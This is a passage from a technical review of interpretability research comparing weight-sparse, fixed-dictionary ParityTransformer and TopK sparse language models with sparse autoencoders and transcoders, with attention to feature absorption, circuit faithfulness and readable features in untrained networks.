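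The exact rates are rough, because changing the language model that writes the rules moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules are also limited in what they can express. One weight in OpenAI's circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when a rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could use tokens up to eight back. Weights that depend on something further back, or on meaning, will fail the test even if their role is simple.

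Comparing models weight by weight also somewhat favours sparse ones. If a dense model spreads one simple job over a hundred weights, each weight has a tiny effect that is hard to describe, even though the job itself may be easy to describe as a direction. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that weights with larger effects were more likely to pass. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how concentrated a model's computation is rather than how understandable it is.

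The study partly answers the replication. It leaves every other weight in place, so the search cannot delete parts that would have cancelled out, and the final normalization changes little. Each weight's description must hold across ordinary text, not only on a narrow set of prompts. One of the sparse models is Drori's own, and far more weights pass the stricter test in it than in the matching dense model. Weight-sparse training therefore produced some readable parts even in the family of models where pruning gave misleading circuits, which supports Drori's view that the pruning is at fault.

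Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's work doesn't show that the circuits are faithful, though. They say their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The weight for "import" and "from" would have the same rule whether it made some next token more likely or prevented a mistake by another part of the network. Removing one weight at a time also misses redundant weights.

The neuron the researchers studied most closely in Drori's sparse model shows how much a label can leave out, even without pruning. Its activations suggest that it detects verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise its activation on verbs of speech. Others lower it on "thought" and "believed", on "would" and "could", or at commas and full stops. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

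## A transformer with a fixed dictionary of features

In codebook and weight-sparse models, training determines which vectors or neurons the network uses. In Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer, a formula fixes the direction of every feature before training begins, so training determines only what each direction represents. If the features turn out to be readable, the network must have adapted to directions that its designers chose without looking at any text.

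The model resembles GPT-2, with a bottleneck in front of every MLP. The bottleneck rewrites the incoming vector as a weighted sum of a few fixed directions, scales the sum to the original vector's length, and passes it to the MLP:

x̂ = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Here φᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength, which can be positive or negative. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The main model has 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers. Each bottleneck has 34,816 features, of which 48 are active on each token.

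### Computing a direction from a number

Let d be the length of the residual stream, which is 2,048 in the main model. The first d features are simply the stream's separate channels, so φᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. A parity rule gives all the others:

φᵢ = (1/√d) × (a list of d signs)

The rule uses a fixed table, M, with one row of binary digits for each position. The sign at a position is plus if the binary form of i and that position's row both have a 1 in an even number of places, and minus if the number is odd.

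With d = 8, the same construction has rows of six digits. Features 1 to 8 are the channels, so 9 and 10 are the first that the parity rule produces:

| Row of M | Feature 9 (001001) | Feature 10 (001010) |
|---|---|---|
| 000000 | + | + |
| 001001 | + | − |
| 010101 | − | + |
| 011110 | − | + |
| 100111 | − | − |
| 101010 | − | + |
| 110011 | − | − |
| 111100 | − | − |

In the third row, 010101 and 001001 both have a 1 in only one position, so feature 9 gets a minus. The overlap between two such features is the number of rows where their signs agree minus the number where they differ, all divided by d. Features 9 and 10 agree in four rows and differ in four, so they are exactly orthogonal. The rule can produce 64 sign patterns in these eight dimensions, and no two of them overlap by more than 0.5.

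Larger tables do much better. Mack and colleagues took M from the theory of error-correcting codes, where it helps to have strings of digits that differ in about half their places. They prove that for any two features

|φᵢ · φⱼ| ≤ (1 + 2√d)/d

which is about 0.045 when d is 2,048. The typical overlap is nearer 0.02. If 47 other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, they shift the reading of a given feature by about 0.15, which still leaves a clear difference between on and off.

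The formula also saves memory because M has only 2,048 rows of 22 digits. Bottlenecks with learned dictionaries of similar size would increase the model from 1.3 to 4.5 billion parameters.

### Searching from the top down

Scoring every feature on every token would be slow, so the bottleneck arranges its features in levels and searches downwards. A smaller, three-level version of the model shows how this works:

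1. It scores all 1,024 channels and keeps 16.
2. Each of those leads to 256 of the 32,768 features on the next level. The bottleneck scores these and keeps 32.
3. Each of the 32 leads to 256 of the 131,072 features on the lowest level. The bottleneck scores these and keeps 64.

It therefore scores at most 13,312 of its 164,864 features, or about 8 percent. The main model stops after two levels, with 16 active channels and 32 active parity features. In both versions, a feature below the top level can be active only if the search reaches it through an active feature above, so a direction that matches the incoming vector well may never be scored.

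The constraint increases the compute needed for training. Mack and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 20 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.81, while a dense model of the same size reached 2.83 after 3 billion. Besides needing 6.7 times as many tokens, the constrained model takes 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process each one, depending on its size and number of levels. Multiplying these figures gives 8 to 14 times the training compute of a dense model. The lower end fits the 1.3-billion-parameter model, because the slowdown of 2.1 comes from the small three-level version. Even the upper end is far below the 100 to 1,000 times that weight-sparse transformers need.

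### Would any dictionary do?

Nothing about English makes feature 9 a good direction for months or surnames. Mack and colleagues hypothesise that any nearly orthogonal dictionary with more directions than dimensions will produce interpretable features if the network has to pass information through it sparsely.

A two-dimensional example shows how that could happen. Suppose a network has to tell months from surnames, and only one dictionary direction may be active at a time. If the dictionary is east (1, 0) and north (0, 1), training can use east for months and north for surnames. If the designers rotate the dictionary by 45 degrees, training can use (0.71, 0.71) for months and (−0.71, 0.71) for surnames, and adjust the MLP's incoming weights to match. Both networks make the same predictions. The choice of direction therefore reveals nothing about months, even though in each network the MLP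 receives the information that a token is a month only through the direction chosen.

One can reasonably call a feature from a fixed dictionary faithful. A computational unit has to affect later computation and keep the same role, and a feature can do both even if the network would not have picked its direction on its own. Ordinary networks also compute along axes that people fixed in advance. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the features learned in training have to fit the existing neurons. A neuron's arbitrary place in the list is not a reason to dismiss it if it detects months.

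Besides fixing directions, the design gives every token 48 features, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. If a token calls for ten concepts, the other 38 features still have to be used for something, and if it calls for two hundred, some concepts have to share features. The levels also impose a hierarchy that language may not follow. Changing the number of features per token or the number of levels could therefore produce a different list of concepts, and each list would be true only of the network it came from.

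A feature's positive and negative values have unrelated meanings, which is some evidence for this less favourable reading. Probably nothing in the text pairs those meanings, whereas the design allowed each feature two signs and training used both.

The fixed dictionary imposes the directions, but it is unclear how much of the list of concepts it also imposes. To find out, a researcher could train the same model with several dictionaries and several budgets, then match features across models by the tokens that activate them. If the lists stayed the same when the dictionary changed, the concepts would not depend on the choice of dictionary, though they might still depend on the budget.

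*deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, an Alignment Forum post, gives the hypothesis some outside support. It describes SAEs whose sparse layer sits between additional dense layers, so that a feature no longer has to correspond to one direction in the language model's activations. The features were at least as interpretable as those of a standard SAE. The post argues that this would be rather surprising if SAEs worked only because superposition accurately describes language models. Sparsity may produce much of the readability by itself. That would help explain why an arbitrary dictionary works, but it would also make readability weaker evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units.

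Mack and colleagues got less interpretable features from a bottleneck before attention, which counts against the broadest version of the hypothesis. A sparse, nearly orthogonal dictionary was evidently not enough there, so the dictionary's position in the network matters too.

### Editing features to flip an answer

If the features are units, changing a few of them should change the model's answer. Mack and colleagues tested this on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already studied:

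- After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", the model should prefer "Mary".
- After "The nurse said that", it predicts "she" or "he" from the stereotype of the occupation.
- After "The war lasted from 1743 to 17", it should continue with a later year.

The researchers paired each prompt with another that has a different answer, such as one about a mechanic. They then edited the first prompt's features one at a time, always choosing the edit that brought the rebuilt activation closest to the second prompt's. After one, two or four edits, they inserted the rebuilt activation into the model and checked whether the answer had flipped. They ran the same test on a dense model with four types of SAE, also with 48 active features.

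The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three tasks, though the difference was smaller on the task with names. Mack and colleagues suggest this is because that task depends mostly on attention, and the bottleneck covers only the MLPs.

The comparison is uneven, however, because an edit in the ParityTransformer could replace one active feature with another, while an edit in an SAE could change the strength of only one feature. If the first prompt activates P where the second activates Q, swapping them takes one edit in the ParityTransformer but two in the SAE, one to switch P off and one to switch Q on. This difference alone could halve the number of edits the ParityTransformer needs.

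On the pronoun and year tasks, the researchers also edited the two models at different layers, the ParityTransformer at layers 6 and 10 and the dense model at layer 1. They chose these layers by exchanging activations at every token but made the edits only at the last token. In "The nurse said that", the occupation comes two words before the end. At layer 1, attention may not yet have brought much information about it to the last token, in which case even a perfect edit there could not change the pronoun. The gap was smallest on the task with names, the only one where they edited both models at the same layer, 11. Replacing the whole activation at the last token, without a sparse code, would show how much any edit there could have achieved.

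Finally, the edited vector replaces the residual stream after the layer, so the test measures how later layers respond to the features and does not isolate the MLP that reads the code. The year task also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs in each run. The experiment shows that a small number of features can control an answer, but the advantage over SAEs could come partly from the experimental setup.

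### Steering towards a concept

To test steering, Mack and colleagues chose 100 simple concepts, such as religion, space and war. They found the features that were more active in texts about each concept, strengthened them, and had the model continue 30 news openings. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2, once for the concept and once for fluency.

The highest average concept score was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the dense model with an SAE. Both are low, since even a score of 0.5 means only "very subtle hints". The ParityTransformer's fluency fell much less than the dense model's as the steering became stronger. The researchers attribute this to the later bottlenecks, which each keep only the strongest features and discard much of the unnatural disturbance that steering adds.

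That would be useful for controlling a model. It is less informative about the model's computational units, because a layer that filtered out small disturbances would protect fluency whatever its features stood for. Mack and colleagues also steered every layer of the ParityTransformer at once but only one layer of the dense model, because that was what worked best for each. The difference in scores therefore doesn't measure the quality of the features alone.

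### Feature absorption

The ParityTransformer's clearest advantage over SAEs concerns a fault that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption. A feature that seems to detect a general concept stays off on some examples of it, because a more specific feature represents the concept there instead. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found a feature that was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead.

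An SAE gains by doing this. Let s be a direction for "starts with S" and h a direction for the word "short", at right angles to each other. The activation on "short" is then s + h. There are two ways to reconstruct it exactly:

- A dictionary with the directions s and h needs two active features.
- A dictionary with the directions s and s + h needs only one.

Both dictionaries also reconstruct every other word beginning with S. Training rewards an SAE for using few features, which favors the dictionary with s + h. In that dictionary, the general feature no longer fires on "short".

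In Gemma, the feature for "short" contained some of the S direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 to a probe for the first letter. It was also about five times as active as the general feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had much effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't get rid of it.

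Mack and colleagues measured absorption with the benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which tests for letter features that stay off while others compensate. They compared the ParityTransformer with a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, both trained on a dense model. A Matryoshka SAE learns nested dictionaries of increasing size.

| | ParityTransformer | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
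|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.180 |
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

The TopK SAE's high score shows that limiting the number of active features doesn't prevent absorption. A fixed dictionary prevents the kind of absorption seen in the SAE, because the features' directions can't move towards each other and their overlap can never exceed 0.045. Part of the low score may therefore follow from the formula.

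The network could still produce the same gap if the feature for S stayed off on "short" and the MLP learned to treat the feature for "short" as representing both the word and its first letter. The low score suggests that this rarely happens with first letters, but they are only one kind of hierarchy. The search may discourage it, since a specific feature can be active only when a feature above it is, but the feature above it need not represent the more general concept.

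Features with low absorption can still have other faults. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes one, in which an SAE with too few features mixes parts of correlated concepts into one feature. Making an SAE narrower can reduce absorption while making this mixing worse. The absorption score also doesn't count the double meanings of the ParityTransformer's signed features.

### Detecting a concept and removing it

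The ParityTransformer leads only slightly on sparse probing, which predicts a concept from the few features most closely associated with it. This lead is also weak evidence that the network uses those features, as the truth features in Gemma showed.

The same comparison includes tests of disentanglement, meaning how well features keep different concepts apart. In tests of this kind, Karvonen and colleagues set a small group of features to zero and check whether a probe can no longer detect the matching concept but still detects the others. The ParityTransformer did much worse on the disentanglement tests, scoring 0.060 and 0.001 on two of them, compared with 0.175 and 0.080 for the TopK SAE and 0.398 and 0.275 for the Matryoshka SAE.

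A network can do well on probing tests and badly on removal tests if many of its features represent the same concept. Suppose a hundred features each detect sports writing reasonably well. The best one will make a good probe, but if twenty are deleted, a probe can still detect the topic from the other eighty. If this is what happens in the ParityTransformer, a feature labelled "sports" is only one of many that represent the topic. Mack and colleagues point out that the benchmark doesn't recommend these tests for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, because the results are noisy. That is a good reason not to rely on the exact scores, although the SAEs did clearly better on a dense model of the same size.

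The lower interpretability score is also hard to dismiss because the ParityTransformer in these tests was trained with two auxiliary losses, one for reconstruction and one for variance, which Mack and colleagues had added to raise its interpretability scores. The loss of 2.81 and the cost figures come from a version without them. The results therefore can't show how readable the features would be if the model were trained only on next-token prediction with the bottleneck. A fairer test of the any-dictionary hypothesis would score both versions.

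Karvonen and colleagues also recommend comparing methods at several levels of sparsity, because many scores change with the number of active features. The table gives one score per method, from one layer, so a different number of active features could widen or narrow the gaps between methods and perhaps change some of the rankings.

### What passes outside the bottleneck

The features describe only what the MLPs receive, because attention still reads the unrestricted residual stream. Mack and colleagues left attention unchanged partly because researchers know less about how to decompose it. They think of an MLP as imitating a very wide network with few active neurons and few connections, which suits a sparse code, but they have no equally clear picture of attention.

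The pronoun task gives some idea of how much this could matter. To select layers for the editing experiment, the researchers patched in each MLP's output from the paired prompt. Patching the most influential MLP moved the preference between "he" and "she" 94 percent of the way to the paired prompt's preference in the dense model, but only 15 percent of the way in the ParityTransformer.

The rest of the effect could be spread over the other MLPs, all of which have bottlenecks, or it could run through attention, which has none. Training rewards good predictions whether or not they use the restricted path, so a network might learn to use attention for computation that its MLPs would otherwise do. Exchanging all the MLP outputs at once, and then all the attention outputs, would better show how much of the pronoun choice the sparse codes can explain.

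## A TopK transformer used as an answer key

Mack and colleagues constrained their network to make it readable. Korznikov and colleagues also wanted their Sparse Transformer to be readable, but mainly so that they could use it to check SAEs and transcoders. An ordinary language model comes with no list of its real features to check against. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from predefined features with realistic correlations and hierarchies. Those features don't come from language, though, and Korznikov and colleagues wanted an answer key from a network that had learned from text.

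### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The main model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. It learned from 4.9 billion tokens of short children's stories that GPT-4 had written. Its attention is ordinary, but each MLP has 8,192 neurons and computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

with K = 8. Row i of V_in is neuron i's key, the direction it reads from the vector x. Column i of V_out is its value vector, vᵢ, which the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. The output is therefore the sum of the terms aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is neuron i's activation, and at most eight terms are nonzero.

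In a layer with four neurons and K = 2, suppose V_in x is (0.9, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5). ReLU turns this into (0.9, 0, 0.2, 0.5), TopK turns that into (0.9, 0, 0, 0.5), and the output is 0.9v₁ + 0.5v₄.

The models in *TopK Language Models* already had such a limit, which their designers phased in during training. In a layer this wide, many neurons might never reach the top eight, so every 1,000 steps Korznikov and colleagues reset any neuron that had almost stopped firing.

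They trained 35 models, with seven widths from 256 to 16,384 neurons and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). This formula fits the final losses fairly well:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here M is the number of neurons divided by 256. The exponent of K is about 0.4 times that of M, so lowering K from 64 to 8 without changing the loss requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide (8^0.4). Korznikov and colleagues see this as a path to larger interpretable models.

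The constraint has a larger effect when the main model is compared with a dense network, which has no limit. The main model has M = 32 and about the same loss as a dense model with M = 4, so the constraint required eight times as many neurons. The formula is rough. It predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, but the actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half the difference the formula predicts between K = 8 and K = 64 at this width, so the formula is a weak basis for predictions about much larger models.

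### Two meanings of ground truth

Korznikov and colleagues say their model provides ground truth in two senses. One is structural, in that each MLP output is exactly a sum of a few known vectors. A dense MLP's output is also a sum of known vectors, but TopK makes the sum short, as SAEs assume.

The semantic sense is that each neuron stands for one thing a person can recognise. The researchers had to test this. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly, then used it to sort 20 new examples by whether the neuron was active or silent on them. Guessing would score 0.5.

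| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The dense model of the same width is a useful control because MoE-X and the ordinary mixtures of experts had more neurons than the dense models they were compared with. Here a wide layer without TopK gains little, so most of the improvement must come from sparsity. One weakness of the automated score is that it favours strong activations, because the researchers sampled active examples in proportion to their strength.

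They also inspected 20 random neurons, four from each of layers 0 to 4, at full strength, about half and about a tenth. They report a specific concept for every one, such as planning verbs or loud noises. A neuron in layer 2 responds to the moral of a story, as in "learned a hard lesson", and even its weak activations are on phrases like "learned that". But its role is narrower than that label suggests, because its value vector most strongly promotes "day" and "that", which would continue "learned a lesson" as "learned a lesson that day".

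A neuron in layer 3 is less consistent. It is labeled as a detector of the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "something strange –", and its strongest activations fit that label. But it also fires at half strength at the end of "Earlier that day", and at a tenth on "It" in a sentence about regretting a thrown telephone. It is active on 0.45 percent of tokens, while the average neuron is active on about 0.1 percent, because TopK keeps eight of 8,192 neurons per token. SoLU neurons had the same problem with weak activations. TopK removes a weak activation only if at least eight others are stronger.

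The competition between neurons also makes it hard to interpret an inactive neuron. In the example with four neurons, neuron 3 had an activation of 0.2 before TopK, which set it to zero because neuron 4's activation was higher. If neuron 4's activation had been 0.1, neuron 3 would have stayed active. A neuron for loud noises could therefore be inactive during a loud noise because eight other neurons responded more strongly, and the noise would seem to be missing to someone reading the active neurons.

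All 35 models started from the same random seed and saw the data in the same order. A model trained from a second seed might have neurons for nearly the same concepts, or it might predict the stories equally well using different ones, so the list of neurons may be specific to this one model. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that small models and simple stories also limit the neurons mostly to representing wording, characters' states and storytelling conventions.

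### Circuits for single predictions

If the neurons are computational units, they should also explain predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could support it, using two measures:

faithfulness = P(circuit only) / P(full model)

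completeness = P(circuit removed) / P(full model)

In both cases, P is the probability of the right word, and the removed neurons are set to zero. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For "eat", a circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20. The early neurons respond to the last few words and to a character being hungry, while the later ones promote verbs and "eat" itself.

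The researchers repeated this for 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, they reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Removing the circuit had a less consistent effect. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but without them the model still gave "mirror" 90 percent of its original probability. Removing 20 neurons still left it at 62 percent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways.

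Each token activates at most 40 of the model's 40,960 neurons, so a prompt of about ten tokens activates at most about 400, and the rest are already at zero. The twelve neurons should therefore be compared with those 400 rather than with the full 40,960. This also makes one of the baselines very weak. Korznikov and colleagues report that removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect on "eat", but a random set of 11 would include only about 0.1 active neurons on average. Removing 11 random neurons that are active on the prompt would be a fairer comparison. They also give no circuit sizes for their dense models, so it is unclear how much TopK shrinks the circuits.

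The circuits contain only MLP neurons, and all 40 attention heads stay active, so the circuits leave out a large part of the computation, as they did in the ParityTransformer. Each circuit also explains only one prediction on one prompt, while Gao and colleagues required a single circuit to cover a whole task. Some circuits give the right word a higher probability than the full model does. With 20 neurons, the probability of "chase" was 1.11 times its original value, because the neurons left out had, on balance, lowered it.

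Replacing activations with zero is more natural here than in a dense model, since a typical neuron is already at zero on 99.9 percent of tokens. But zeroing everything outside the circuit at once still creates a state that never occurs normally, and the final normalization could magnify what remains, as it did in Drori's circuits. In another experiment, the researchers multiplied the hunger neuron's activation by −5, which made "eat" and "ate" less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. ReLU never produces a negative activation, so the experiment shows that the neuron's value vector affects eating words, but it doesn't show how the model uses the neuron in its normal range.

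Researchers could better test whether the loud-noise neuron keeps the same role by removing it across many stories, whether it is strongly or weakly active. They would then check whether the same kinds of prediction get worse each time.

### Checking SAEs and transcoders

For the comparison with SAEs and transcoders, the structural sense of ground truth is enough, because the question is only whether a method finds the vectors the layer uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained both methods on layer 2. If y is the output of that MLP, the two methods learn these approximations (leaving out constant terms):

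SAE: y ≈ W_dec · TopK(W_enc y)

Transcoder: y ≈ W_out · TopK(W_in x)

The original transcoder, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), used a penalty on total activation to encourage sparsity. Here both methods have 8,192 features and K = 8, the same as the MLP. This setup favours them, because someone studying an ordinary model doesn't know how many features to look for.

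For each of the MLP's value vectors, the researchers found the learned output direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities over all the neurons. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465, while 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The two methods' scores correspond to angles of about 45 and 62 degrees, so neither method's directions are very close to the value vectors on average.

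The order stayed the same when the researchers changed K or the kind of sparsity. These are averages over three training runs:

| Setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, K = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, K = 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, K = 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The SAE's result is surprising at first, because the layer's outputs have the structure an SAE assumes. Each output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a list of 8,192, and nothing prevents the SAE from learning that list. The SAE also receives y, while the transcoder has to predict y from x. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives, since an SAE can reconstruct outputs well using directions other than the layer's own vectors, while a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's mapping from x to y.

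Another, simpler reason is that different neurons can produce the same y. Suppose three neurons have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If only the first two are active, each at strength 1, the output is (1, 1). If only the third is active, at strength 1.41, the output is again (1, 1). The SAE receives the same vector in both cases, so it must activate the same features. The transcoder receives x, which can differ between the two cases.

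Exact coincidences like this should be rare in 256 dimensions, but near-coincidences could still cause errors in an encoder that chooses the active features in one step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that no such encoder can recover every possible sparse code when there are more features than dimensions. So an SAE that can represent the true list of vectors might still get a lower error with a different list.

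A better encoder would probably not be enough to fix this. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) compared SAEs on artificial data with a slower method that searches for the best sparse code separately for each input. The slower method recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true dictionary, even with 10,000 features. It did hardly any better than the SAE when given the SAE's dictionary, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

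Their results also suggest that the neurons in the Sparse Transformer should be recoverable from y. In their experiments, k active features out of N needed roughly

2k × ln(N/k)

dimensions. For 8 out of 8,192, this is 16 × ln 1,024, or about 111, and the layer has 256. The estimate is rough because the value vectors of a trained network may overlap more than artificial ones. But it suggests that the output usually contains enough information to identify the active neurons, and that the hard part is learning the directions.

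Good reconstruction is poor evidence that a transcoder or an SAE has found the units a layer computes with. A transcoder could have almost no error if it copied the MLP's keys and value vectors, but the trained one reached an error of about 1 percent with directions that are typically far from the real ones. The SAE's error was only 3.8 percent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) reports a similar result on artificial data, where three of four kinds of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

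Different kinds of mistakes could produce the transcoder's average similarity. It could be merging neurons in pairs, since a direction that merges two perpendicular value vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. It could also be copying about three fifths of the neurons perfectly and finding the rest no better than chance. Merging would be less of a problem if the two neurons nearly always fired together, since one could then argue that the pair is the unit. Counting how many neurons have a near-perfect match would help distinguish these possibilities.

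### Transcoders also find neurons in dense models

Transcoders often find neurons in ordinary models too. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for features whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. These features accounted for more than half of all feature activations in the late layers of the dense Gemma models. When the researchers trained two transcoders on the same layer from different random starts, most of the features that appeared in both matched a neuron in this way.

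They also compared how the MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement. The features that match neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together scored 0.05. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' view that transcoders partly recover a layer's real parts. It also suggests that the remaining features, even if readable, have little to do with how the layer responds.

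If transcoders find an MLP's neurons even when those neurons respond to several things, a high score on the answer key shows only that a method finds neurons. A method that copied every polysemantic neuron of a dense model would get a perfect score without making the neurons any easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski think neurons are a better basis for explanations than most researchers assume, because the neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. Over a wider range of activations, the neurons were harder to interpret than the transcoder features.

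### Compressing the sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse layer to study superposition. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons (the student) to reproduce the output of layer 2, which has 8,192 neurons (the teacher), so that the student would have to store more features than it had neurons. The student's squared error was 7.8 percent.

To see where the student stores a teacher neuron, the researchers averaged each student neuron's activation over the tokens where that teacher neuron was active, then scaled the averages to add up to 1. About 20 student neurons held 80 percent of a teacher neuron's total, and each student neuron drew 80 percent of its own total from about 150 teacher neurons. One student neuron helped store four unrelated teacher neurons, including one for body parts after "own" and one for expressions of time after "upon".

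Most of the difference between 20 and 150 arises because the teacher has eight times as many neurons as the student. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons is linked to 20 student neurons, there are 163,840 links, an average of 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. Korznikov and colleagues call this difference the expected signature of superposition, but the informative number is 20, because the student could have spread each feature over hundreds of neurons.

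Even that number is hard to interpret, because up to seven other teacher neurons are active on the same token, and the average includes their student neurons too. The same problem affects the researchers' finding that teacher neurons that often fire together have more similar sets of student neurons than those that rarely do. They compare this to feature absorption, but if two teacher neurons always fired on the same tokens, their averages would be identical whatever the student had learned. Feeding the student one teacher neuron's key direction at a time would avoid this problem.

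The weights provide better evidence. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues took a weighted average of the key or value vectors of its teacher neurons and compared it with the student neuron's actual weights. The typical cosine similarity was 0.60, against 0.15 when they shuffled the teacher neurons. A student neuron's weights are therefore partly a mixture of its teacher neurons' weights, but a cosine of 0.60 leaves nearly two thirds of the weight vector's squared length unexplained.

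This experiment shows that a dense layer can store thousands of sparse features in far fewer neurons, which makes those neurons polysemantic. It does not show that ordinary dense models, which learn from text, become polysemantic in the same way. The student was trained only to copy an existing sparse layer, so it was bound to contain some compressed version of that layer's features.

Compressing a dense layer also leaves few of its neurons intact. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained students to imitate an ordinary MLP with 10,240 neurons from Gemma 3 4B. In a student of the same width, 72.6 percent of the original neurons had a close match, compared with only 0.9 percent in a student an eighth as wide. In a student a quarter as wide, no neuron closely matched an original neuron that fires on an opening parenthesis, but several neurons for other punctuation and for digits together reproduced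 part of its effect. Narrow students evidently mix their teachers' neurons whether or not the teacher was sparse, so the mixing in Korznikov and colleagues' student is not by itself evidence that dense models contain hidden sparse features.

One of the 35 models, the dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, is a good candidate for testing this. It has the same width as the student and about the same loss as the Sparse Transformer, but it was trained directly on the stories. Researchers could run it and the Sparse Transformer on the same text and check whether each dense neuron is active when a particular mixture of sparse neurons is active. If a few sparse neurons predicted each dense neuron well on new stories, and much better than shuffled ones did, the sparse features would describe something in a network that wasn't trained to imitate them.

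## Whether the constraint creates the features it finds

A close match between sparse and dense neurons would suggest that training forms such units with or without a TopK limit. But readable units can have other origins. A constraint might do any of three things:

- It might reveal units that training would form anyway, by removing the interference that hides them.
- It might select one of several sets of units that would do the job equally well.
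- It might produce readable patterns that owe nothing to what the network learned, because they come from the text or from the way researchers look for them.

Units selected by the constraint can still be faithful to the constrained network, but they are a poor guide to a dense model, which could do the same job with other units. Circuits have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two circuits each keep nearly all of a model's performance on a task but share few connections. Patterns that don't come from learning are little evidence of what either the constrained or the dense network learned to compute.

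To test whether the constraint creates the features, researchers can look for equally readable patterns in an untrained network. They can also change the constraint or the random seed and check whether training arrives at the same units. They need both tests because agreement between two seeds does not show that either network learned anything. A feature for one common word, for example, could appear in every network given the same text, trained or not.

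### Readable features in untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. Another version kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. A third used each model's weights from before training. As a control, they gave each token in the trained model a new random embedding every time it appeared.

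A language model described 100 features sampled from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a passage. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Training affected the smaller models' scores more.

A random network can have readable features because it still treats each word consistently. "Tuesday" starts from the same embedding each time, and fixed random layers transform it in much the same way. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features, a₁f₁ + a₂f₂. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

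a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂)

If two features are active in an input, a random transformation can change their directions but leave only those two active, with the same strengths, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve sparse structure in the input, or even add to it. Toy experiments gave some support to both ideas.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew in later layers, while in the random models the strongest activations were mostly limited to one or a few tokens per feature. Training evidently produced more abstract features, but the interpretability score did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find learned features in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find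 none.

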